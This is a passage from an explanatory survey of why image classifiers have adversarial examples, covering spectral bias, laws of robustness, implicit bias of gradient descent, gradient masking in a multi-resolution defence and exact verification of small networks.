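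Architecture still affects how heavily a network depends on fine detail. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave low-pass test images to networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, VGG-19 classified 61% correctly, ResNet-18 47% and DenseNet-121 27%. All three networks had trained on the same images with the same settings, and each classified between 89% and 93% of ordinary images correctly.

Image classifiers don't always use predictive high-frequency detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest-frequency 14×14 block of coefficients from MNIST's 28×28 images, and a ResNet-18 trained on what remained still reached 98.7% accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary MNIST classified only 16% of these high-pass images correctly, so it had hardly learned to use the fine detail. The 98.7% result contradicts Caro and colleagues' explanation for the missing kernel-size effect on MNIST, which is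 that the dataset has no useful high-frequency information. Networks probably ignore the high frequencies in MNIST because the low frequencies are already sufficient.

### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture tasks

Networks can neglect fine detail even when it would make them more accurate. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue, textiles and ground surfaces. They grouped the DCT coefficients into diagonals from low to high frequency, removed one diagonal at a time from the test images, and measured how much accuracy fell. Most of the loss came from a few of the lowest diagonals. On ground surfaces, the lowest diagonal alone had an accuracy contribution of 28%, although it contains only the average colour of the image.

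They then trained new networks on images without the lowest diagonals and tested them on images filtered in the same way. Accuracy rose by up to 10%. A ResNet-50's accuracy on tissue samples, for example, rose from 84% to 88%. The best result on textiles came from removing 17 diagonals, which contain about 0.3% of the coefficients in a 224×224 image. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose by 0.6%, not far above the variation between runs.

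Removing part of an image can't add information, so the networks trained on complete images had access to the same fine detail and made poorer use of it. The simple version of the data explanation, in which a network uses whatever predicts best, must therefore be wrong. Small kernels can't be responsible either, because two small vision Transformers behaved similarly. Şirin and colleagues attribute the result to a bias towards simple features such as shading and camera effects, which are few and easy to learn. Pretraining on large datasets helped in some cases. Removing the lowest diagonals improved the accuracy of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, by at most 1.5%, and hardly affected the larger DINOv3 at first. But it sharply reduced the accuracy of CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

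The shortcut makes a network vulnerable to low-frequency corruption. Fog lowered accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, while mild blur had little effect. Training without the lowest-frequency diagonals recovered up to 40% under fog. Şirin and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks, but these results suggest that an attack on a texture classifier should search the lowest frequencies as well as the high ones.

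Some of the accuracy gain may come from a change of scale. Şirin and colleagues normalised each filtered dataset by its own standard deviation. Low frequencies supply most of the contrast in a photograph, so removing them and then normalising magnifies the detail that remains. Wang and colleagues had suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, might similarly help networks learn from high frequencies, which are usually weak. Magnifying the fine detail without removing the low frequencies would show how much of the gain comes from scale.

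An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues on artificial data also suggests that a feature's size affects whether a network uses it. Each data point had two features, and either one could separate the classes perfectly. Along one direction, a single cut separated the classes, with the points at a distance ε on either side. Along the other, the classes alternated every 10 units, so a network needed several cuts and an output with a higher function frequency. When ε was below 0.2, the network relied almost entirely on the alternating feature. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the single cut. At ε = 1, the network therefore chose a boundary at most 1 unit from each point, although the alternating feature allowed a distance of 5.

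## If training favours smooth functions, why do adversarial examples exist?

The network in that experiment learned the simpler function rather than the one with the wider margin. This fits spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones, which Xu and colleagues call the frequency principle. "Frequency" here means function frequency unless it is called spatial.

Spectral bias doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because a function can be fragile (change its answer after a tiny change to the image) without being sharp (swing up and down within a short distance). Researchers have offered four main explanations for why trained networks are fragile. Only one, that networks fit mislabelled examples with narrow spikes, requires a sharp function.

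### Why low frequencies come first

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve from 200 evenly spaced samples. The curve was the sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. In a similar experiment, they randomly changed the weights of a trained network, and this disrupted the high-frequency waves most. They concluded that a network can express high frequencies only if its weights are finely tuned to work together.

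The order of learning can be derived for a linearised network, one whose weights move so little during training that its output changes linearly with them. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights, let e(x) be the error at x, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. A gradient step of size η then changes the error at x by

−η Σ K(x, x′) e(x′), with K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′),

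where the sum runs over the training inputs x′. The function K is the training kernel. It is large when a change in the weights that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x.

The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of error that K rescales without changing their shape. If the error has the shape of an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After t small steps, the share of the original error that remains is about

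exp(−ηλt).

If the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are waves, and λ falls as their frequency rises. This is because neighbouring inputs have similar gradients, so a step that raises the output at one input also raises it nearby. Neighbouring inputs need the same correction when the error is a slow wave, but when it is a fast wave they need opposite corrections, which largely cancel. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite an analysis by Basri and colleagues that finds the same ordering for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

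If the eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/k², where k is the frequency, a wave of frequency 10 takes 100 times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1. When the error at frequency 1 has fallen to 1% of its starting value, more than 95% of the error at frequency 10 remains.

The formula gives the order in which a network learns but doesn't limit what it can learn. Any error component with a positive eigenvalue eventually disappears, so a network trained for long enough can fit very jagged labels. The derivation also assumes squared error and a linearised network, and neither assumption usually holds for image classifiers.

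Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training*, extended the frequency principle to cross-entropy loss and to adversarial training in 2023. They proved that the part of the loss gradient that comes from frequencies above κ is at most a constant times

max(N, dᵈ) · κ^(−2s),

where N is the number of training examples, d is the number of input values, and s measures the smoothness of the activation function (1 for ReLU, the common activation that sets negative values to zero). This gives a rate of decay but no useful limit for images. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, dᵈ has more than ten thousand digits.

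Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are more informative. The high-frequency part of the error fell more slowly in adversarial training than in ordinary training. This is plausible because a robust classifier must keep its prediction constant in a region around each training image and still change it between classes.

### Function frequency in real classifiers

To test for spectral bias on images, Rahaman and colleagues took two classes of MNIST digits and added a wave to the labels that varied with the norm of the image. Low-frequency waves worsened the best validation loss (the loss on images held out from training), while high-frequency waves hardly changed it, even when they were strong. The network learned the true labels before the high-frequency wave, so the validation loss dipped early and then rose.

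Fridovich-Keil and colleagues adapted this test to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They moved part of each label's probability from the correct class to the others, with the amount varying as a sine of the image's norm. To detect when a network started to learn the wave, they compared its validation loss on the original labels with its validation loss on the altered ones. The network learned low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not learn the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given wave more easily.

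They also measured frequency along straight lines between test images, using 200 pairs from each CIFAR-10 class and 200 from each of the 45 combinations of two classes. During training, the frequency fell along lines within a class and rose along lines between classes. The gap was larger for more accurate models and grew with more training data and better data augmentation. On ImageNet, the frequency between classes also rose. Within classes, it fell for ResNets but rose for some other architectures, though more slowly than between classes.

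An accurate classifier is therefore not equally smooth everywhere. It changes little within a class and more quickly near a boundary.

In another test, they made the label wave depend on how much of a chosen spatial pattern the image contained. The network was most sensitive to the wave when the pattern had a low but nonzero spatial frequency. They suggest this may be because photographs vary most in those directions, which gives the network more examples per cycle of the wave. The architecture could also be responsible. Neither test measures how steep the function is in the direction an attacker would choose.

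### Small changes can add up

The checkerboard classifier is linear, and it fails because a thousand tiny pixel changes all push its score the same way. This can also happen without a special pattern. Suppose a classifier's score is w · x, where the weight vector w has length 1 and each of the d input values is about 1 in size, so the input has length about √d. If w points in a random direction relative to x, the score is typically about 1 in size, so moving the input a distance of about 1 is enough to change the score's sign. With 3,072 values, the input has length about 55, so a change of about 2% of that length is enough, even though the function doesn't oscillate at all.

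Nonlinear networks with random weights behave similarly. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) summarises proofs from 2020 to 2022 that small L2 perturbations change the output's sign in many random ReLU networks. Since training starts from random weights, a network is probably fragile before training. As Melamed et al. point out, this doesn't explain why it is still fragile after training.

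A large number of inputs isn't enough to make a classifier fragile either. If w points along a direction that separates the classes by a distance proportional to √d, the score and the distance to the boundary also grow in proportion to √d. The classifier in the example is fragile because its weights lie mostly in directions that do little to separate the classes. A full explanation has to show why training puts the weights in those directions or leaves them there.

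### Directions that training leaves free

Melamed and colleagues give one reason, based on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons trained on data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Every gradient step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the change also lies in that subspace. The part of the weights at right angles to the subspace stays at its random starting value, so the trained network still responds to patterns that no training example contains.

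If ℓ of the d input directions are at right angles to the data, and k of the m hidden neurons are active at a given point on the subspace, then with high probability the slope in those unused directions is at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

With half the neurons active and nine tenths of the directions unused, the slope is at least 0.47. If the slope stayed constant, a move of about 2 would reduce a score of about 1 to zero.

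Melamed and colleagues prove, without that assumption, that a single direction at right angles to the data can change the sign of the output at any point in the subspace, given enough unused directions and enough active neurons of the right sign. But the result is weak at the size of real images. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which for d = 3,072 allows at most eight hidden neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push towards the other class, the theorem's upper bound on the perturbation needed to change the sign of a score of 1 is a length of about 48, compared with 55 for the input itself.

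In experiments on larger networks, they trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, then attacked 200 points with PGD. Starting the first layer with smaller weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted perturbations and to those outside the data subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. The leftover weights therefore caused much, but not all, of the fragility in these networks.

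Penalising large weights also helps. With step size η and penalty strength ρ, the penalty multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηρ) at every step. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, they shrink to about 2% of their original size after 80,000 steps.

Real images lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly in one. On CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions contain 90% of the variance, and 216 contain 95%. The earlier derivation shows why the remaining, low-variance directions train slowly. For a linear score, the eigenvalues of the training kernel are proportional to the variance of the data in each direction, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes 100 times as long to train. Spectral bias and leftover weights are therefore closely related. In both cases, small eigenvalues leave part of the function untrained for a long time.

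Photographs have little variance at high spatial frequencies, so this account predicts that classifiers are easiest to fool with fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured band margins that don't fit that prediction well. The margins were large at high spatial frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet, and they grew on CIFAR-10 when filtering put the training images exactly in a flat subspace.

Weight penalties may explain part of this. Convolution probably matters too, since the network applies the same small kernel at every position in the image. Training that kernel on broad patterns also changes its response to fine ones, so training may leave no weights unchanged. Leftover weights are therefore a doubtful explanation for image classifiers, though a convincing one for small fully connected networks.

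Wherever this explanation applies, the function can be smooth and still have adversarial examples. It only has to slope in directions where the data do not constrain it to be flat.

### Spikes around mislabelled examples

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat with the label "dog", surrounded by correctly labelled cats. A network that fits every label has to switch to "dog" at that photograph and back to "cat" a short distance away. Such a spike does need high function frequencies. Spectral bias implies that the network fits spikes late in training, as happened with the fast label waves on MNIST.

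A spike hardly affects the test error because it takes up so little space. In d dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has 1/2ᵈ of its volume. For d = 100 this fraction is less than 10⁻³⁰, so a randomly chosen test image almost never falls inside a spike, but an attacker can deliberately choose an input that does.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, describe a function that fits its training data with one bump per example:

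f(x) = Σ yᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖),

where g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. If the training inputs are at least 1 apart, each bump reproduces its own label without disturbing the others. These bumps are wide enough to be harmless. But Bubeck and Sellke also note that a function can fit the data with an average squared slope that is exponentially small, so its average slope doesn't show whether it is robust. Measurements of frequency along lines between photographs have a similar blind spot, because such a line would rarely pass through a spike.

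Spikes probably do not cause most adversarial examples for image classifiers. A narrow spike affects only test images within the attacker's budget of it. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random photographs are roughly 20 apart in L2 norm, or forty times RobustBench's budget of 0.5. The nearest pairs are closer, but AutoAttack fools ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on every image. Spikes around mislabelled photographs could explain this only if such photographs were so common that every image had one nearby.

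### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Fitting noisy labels has a cost even without narrow spikes. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower limit on the steepest slope of any function that fits such labels closely. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), the largest change in output per unit of L2 distance between any two inputs. Suppose there are n training examples with d input values each, and the model has p parameters. If its mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − γ, where σ² is the noise in the labels, then with high probability

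Lip(f) ≥ about (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n examples at all, but with only that many its steepest slope must be of order √d. To keep the slope constant it needs about nd parameters.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model's output changes in a controlled way when its parameters change, and no parameter is extremely large.
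- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any function with a limited slope is close to its average value on nearly all inputs, and increasingly so in higher dimensions. Uniform distributions on spheres have this property.
- The labels contain noise, so σ² is greater than zero.

The proof starts with a single function of slope at most L and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function can't be near +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another sizeable share unless L is large. The probability that it fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

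To apply this to real data, we have to choose d. The number of pixels is probably too high, because photographs vary in far fewer ways. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the adversarial training experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is somewhat too high, but closer than the estimate of about 10⁴ from simple curve fitting.

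For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks were too small, but they called the whole discussion highly speculative. The estimate depends heavily on the data's effective dimension. They also cite an effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet. Multiplying that by 14 million images gives about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, in which case the existing networks were already large enough.

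Later work loosened the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded space, which is weaker by a factor of √d. It also showed that the slope must be at least of order n^(1/d), however many parameters there are. This second bound is negligible for images, since 50,000^(1/3072) is barely above 1. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a further extension to common classification losses.

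These bounds give the network size that a smooth fit requires. They don't show that a large network will be robust, because training may not find such a fit. The largest slope may also occur far from any image an attacker can reach.

### Gradient descent can prefer the fragile solution

For some training sets, both a robust and a fragile network can fit the data, but gradient descent converges to the fragile one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* for networks with one hidden ReLU layer when the training inputs all have length √d and are nearly orthogonal to one another.

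They first construct a robust network with one neuron for each training example. A negative offset ensures that each neuron responds only to its own example. Changing the prediction on a training example then requires a perturbation whose length is a constant fraction of √d.

Gradient descent chooses differently because of its implicit bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For these networks, with very small steps and a standard classification loss, earlier work had found that the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the following problem:

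minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where f is the network's output and yᵢ is +1 or −1. In other words, training looks for small weights that still classify every example with some confidence. Vardi and colleagues proved that every such stationary point is fragile when the two classes have comparable sizes and the training set is small enough.

An example shows why adversarial examples still exist. It has 2,500 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, all exactly at right angles to each other. Each input has length 100, and half the inputs belong to each class. The robust network needs 2,500 neurons, but a network with two neurons also fits the data. The first neuron's weights are the sum of all the positive examples divided by 10,000. The second neuron's weights are the same calculation for the negative examples, and its output is subtracted from the score.

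| Network | Hidden neurons | ½‖θ‖² with balanced layers | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example | 2,500 | about 2,500 | at least about 25 |
| One neuron per class | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

The two-neuron network has far smaller weights, so gradient descent favours it. But each neuron adds together 1,250 examples, so an attacker can move an image a little towards every example of the opposite class at once, and these small moves add up. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on every training example. It depends only on the training data, so it also works on other networks trained on the same data.

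In this case the fragile network has the simpler function, a combination of two linear pieces, while the robust network needs a separate bend around every example. Smoothness and robustness therefore conflict here, although spectral bias might lead one to expect them to go together.

This result is consistent with gradient descent solving a form of margin maximisation, because the margin compares the network's output with the size of its weights, not with distances in the input space. According to *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), the normalised margin is a lower bound on L2 robustness for fully connected ReLU networks. Training raises this guaranteed minimum, but another network with a lower guarantee can actually be far more robust.

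The theorem covers only training sets with fewer examples than input dimensions, or ones where few examples lie exactly on the margin. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 input dimensions, and photographs are far from being at right angles to one another. Vardi and colleagues report that the same perturbation still worked in experiments with much larger training sets.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes the limit on the size of the training set. It assumes the data form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, and proves that networks of any width classify new examples well but remain fragile on them, even though robust networks exist. So the extra parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's bound requires for a smooth fit aren't sufficient for robustness.

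The theorems also have strict conditions. In 3,072 dimensions, with cluster centres at a distance of 55 from the origin, they allow at most nine clusters if each has a radius of about 1. If the clusters are as wide as their distance from the origin, the conditions fail for any number of clusters. The theorems show how training can produce fragile networks given enough dimensions, but they do not describe photographs.

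Whether gradient descent leads to fragile solutions depends on the training data and the activation function. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) showed that training on symmetric, linearly separable data finds an exactly linear classifier with the largest possible margin. But adding three points to any such separable dataset can lead training to a linear classifier with a smaller margin. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proof by Min and Vidal that shallow networks with a polynomial version of ReLU learn robust solutions on clustered data.

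### Does a weaker simplicity bias make networks more robust?

If simple functions are fragile, networks with a weaker preference for them might be more robust. Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compared ordinary gradient training with a method that samples the network's frequencies directly. On a one-dimensional curve, the sampling method removed almost all of the spectral bias. On MNIST, networks trained with the sampling method were more robust than ordinary ones to noise in 50 random pixels, but less robust to noise in all 784 pixels, unless noisy validation images were used to decide when to stop training. The experiment used only random noise, so it provides little evidence about worst-case perturbations.

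Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, ran real attacks on larger networks. They fine-tuned CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and varied the strength of the simplicity bias by replacing ReLU with a smoother activation in ResNets and rescaling the normalisation layers in a vision Transformer. They measured simplicity bias as the ratio between the strength of the output's response to low and to high spatial frequencies. This measure is indirect, because a network can respond smoothly to fine detail.

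| Network | Simplicity bias | Low-to-high ratio | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Stronger | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Original | 0.57 | 96.9% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Stronger | 0.85 | 97.0% | 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Weaker | 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Original | 3.18 | 98.1% | 21.7% |

Within each architecture, the version with the stronger simplicity bias was less accurate under PGD. The pattern doesn't hold across architectures, because ResNet-101 had the lowest ratio but was less accurate under attack than ResNet-50.

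A stronger bias did help with unfamiliar photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes, rose from 90.2% to 92.3%. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the bias can help or hurt on unfamiliar data. In their account, a network adopts a more complex feature once there are enough training examples for its better predictions to outweigh its complexity, and that feature may be more or less reliable than the simpler one. They tested this on coloured digits under changed conditions, not on adversarial perturbations.

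The attacks that Chang and colleagues used were probably too weak to settle the matter. At their budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to zero, but PGD left the original ResNet-50 with 41% and a closely related iterative attack left it with 88%. Smoothing the activation may have given PGD more useful gradients without making the network more fragile. Attacks made on the smoothed ResNet-50 also fooled ResNet-101 slightly more often, as one would expect if the gradients were better. Running AutoAttack on the same networks, or measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each of them, would help to show whether smoothing made the network more fragile or only improved the gradients.

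## How far is a benchmark score from worst-case robustness?

If a network keeps 41% accuracy under PGD, it may be fairly robust, or PGD may have missed perturbations that would fool it. How far the score exceeds worst-case robustness depends on the attack and the defence. On adversarially trained networks, different strong attacks tend to give similar scores, but on one prominent defence of another kind, the benchmark score was about 50 percentage points too high on CIFAR-10. In this section, "high-frequency" refers to function frequency, except in the final part, where it again means fine detail in the image.

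### Attack scores are upper bounds

Since attacks can miss damaging perturbations, worst-case robustness lies between two numbers that one can measure:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case robustness ≤ robust accuracy under any attack.

Certified accuracy counts only the images for which somebody has proved that no permitted perturbation works.

Adding attacks can lower the upper bound, as the second Auto-PGD attack did in RobustBench's 50-image example, but the results of the attacks already run don't show how much another attack would lower it.

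Upper bounds are also unreliable for comparing networks. If one network scores 60% under attack and another 55%, their worst-case robustness could be 45% and 54%. The ranking is reliable only if the attack comes about equally close to the worst case on both.

### A ripple that misleads the gradient

Suppose an attack controls a single number t between 0 and 1, and the loss is

t + 0.1 sin(100t).

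The ripple never adds or subtracts more than 0.1, so the loss still climbs from 0 to about 1 as t increases. But the slope of the loss is

1 + 10 cos(100t),

which is negative whenever cos(100t) is below −0.1. This happens at about 47% of points. At nearly half of all starting points, then, the gradient tells the attack to make t smaller. Starting from t = 0 and taking small uphill steps, an attack stops at the first crest, near t = 0.017, with a loss of about 0.12. The highest loss, about 1.06, is near t = 0.96.

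High function frequency can make the gradient misleading. A ripple of height A and frequency ω changes the loss by at most A but changes the slope by up to A·ω, so a ripple too small to affect the prediction can still dominate the gradient. Now suppose the loss has a term like this for each of 1024 pixels, with each ripple at a random point in its cycle. A single FGSM step then moves about 53% of the pixels the right way and 47% the wrong way. Ignoring the ripples' own effect on the loss, the step achieves only about 6% of the increase that a correct step would.

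An attacker who knows about the ripple can easily avoid being misled by it. For any two values of t more than 0.2 apart, the larger value has the higher loss, so the attacker can find the trend without gradients by comparing losses at points that far apart. Averaging the gradient over small random changes to t also works. If these changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the ripple shrinks to about 1% of its height and the averaged slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11.

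This is a form of gradient masking, like the rounded score of the checkerboard classifier. These two remedies are adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs around a particular defence. Ordinary training probably rarely produces ripples this fast, because of spectral bias. Masking is more likely to come from designers, for example when they add randomness to the input or a step that selects among several predictions.

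### The multi-resolution defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence with both of those features. The defence makes four copies of a 32×32 image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. A network then classifies all the copies together.

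The defence also takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the last layer mistake a dog for a car, most earlier layers still predict a dog. They therefore wanted a way to combine the layers that a few fooled ones could not dominate, and called their method CrossMax. Suppose three layers score an image of a dog as follows:

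| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |
| Third, under attack | 0 | 9 |

Averaging gives 1.7 for dog and 3.7 for car, so car wins because of a single fooled layer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−9, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, which changes nothing here because both maximums are zero. It then takes the median for each class, 0 for dog and −1 for car, so dog wins. When combining the layers of one network, the defence uses the third-highest score instead of the median.

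A combination of three such networks scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack's setting for randomised models, with the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these scores to 78% and 51%, above the best entries on RobustBench. But the CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 test images, so sampling alone gives them a standard error of about 4 points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to trust the defence. When they optimised an image to raise the score for a class, the result looked like that class to a person, which suggested the gradients were useful. They hypothesised that a model whose adversarial perturbations typically look meaningful to people will also be robust.

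### What an adaptive attack found

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the published code and began with two checks for gradient masking. In the first, they plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the input space and found a surface full of spikes. The surface became much smoother when they fixed the random noise, shifts and colour changes, and averaging over many random draws also smoothed it on a large scale. The spikes therefore came mainly from randomness, not from a high function frequency in the network itself. However, both causes mislead a gradient in much the same way, and averaging helps with both.

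The second check used a model whose last layer had been retrained so that every image had an adversarial example close by. An adequate attack should then succeed every time, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded in only 60% of cases.

They then built a stronger attack in stages and ran it on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
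| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, with an average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments such as a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search for perturbations, which still had to fool the complete defence. In the dog and car example, the median for each class comes from a single layer, so the gradient contains little information about how to fool the other layers, and the selected layer can change at each step. An average gives the attack a gradient from every layer.

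Using 100 images adds a sampling error of a few percentage points, far too little to explain a drop from 62% to 11%. These figures are still upper bounds, so the worst case may be lower. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger combination that scored 72%, which was not publicly available.

The results also contradict the hypothesis about meaningful perturbations, because the defence's gradients produce recognisable shapes but the network is not very robust. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable perturbations and low robustness under adaptive attack. They conclude that breaking a defence no longer requires new research ideas, only careful use of known techniques, and that running AutoAttack alone is not enough.

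### When the attack leaves the allowed set

An attack score is an upper bound on worst-case robustness only if every perturbation stays within the budget. The first version of the adaptive evaluation broke this rule. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced its reported near-zero accuracy to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original image. When Fort ran the code, the largest change to a pixel value was about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.

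Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures in the table above come from the corrected version. They also began saving the finished images to disk and checking them with a separate program. The correction raised the accuracy under attack from near zero to 11% and 14%, but most of the gap to AutoAttack remained.

Fort ran a properly bounded attack on a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of its network, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the corrected evaluation, because it concerns a different model and is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Even if the figure is accurate, it may be less than half of the 48% estimated with AutoAttack.

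His more interesting objection is that some successful attacks may not be errors. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model's labels. If perturbations of up to 8/255 sometimes change what a small image depicts, the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as mistakes. But two selected images and a short list of answers can't show how common this is. Zhang and colleagues found that some but not all of their perturbations looked meaningful.

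### Attacks against exact verification

For a small network, one can compute the worst case and measure how far an attack falls short of it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for an MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 90 cases. They then used the program Reluplex, which either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. By repeatedly narrowing the distance, they found the size of the smallest successful perturbation to within 0.001.

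| Network | Cases solved exactly | Average L∞ distance, attack | Average L∞ distance, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On average, the exact search improved on the attack by about 12% for both networks. These averages cover only the cases that Reluplex finished. On the ordinary network, those cases had unusually small perturbations, so the gap may differ in the rest.

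If an attack always needed perturbations 12% longer than necessary, the robust accuracy measured with it at 8/255 would be the worst-case accuracy at about 7/255. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench loses 20 points of accuracy between a budget of zero and 8/255, or about 2.5 points for each 1/255, so its score would be roughly 2 points too high. This is only an illustration, since the 12% comes from a tiny network and an older attack.

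Some cases were much worse than the average. In many, the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. The attack had moved away from the best solution at the start and settled in a poorer one. Starting from a random point nearby didn't help much, but starting with a small step towards the exact solution did. Similar losses across many restarts, such as the 100,000 random starts in Mądry and colleagues' experiment, therefore don't rule out a worse perturbation.

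The attack estimated the ratio between the two networks' distances more accurately than it estimated either distance. On the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, the adversarially trained network's average distance was 4.3 times the ordinary network's according to the attack, and the exact ratio was 4.2. The ratios were close because the attack overestimated both distances by similar proportions.

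Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact verification faster. If a ReLU neuron has input x and output y, and x can only lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, these conditions describe the neuron exactly:

y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0, with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting the switch a to 1 forces the ReLU's output y to equal its input x, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. A solver searches for an image in the allowed set and a setting of all the switches for which a wrong class scores higher than the right one. With k switches there are 2ᵏ settings, but a neuron needs no switch if x cannot change sign within the allowed set. Finding many such neurons in advance allowed the method to handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. The method took about 3.5 seconds per image for one MNIST network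 trained to make proofs easier.

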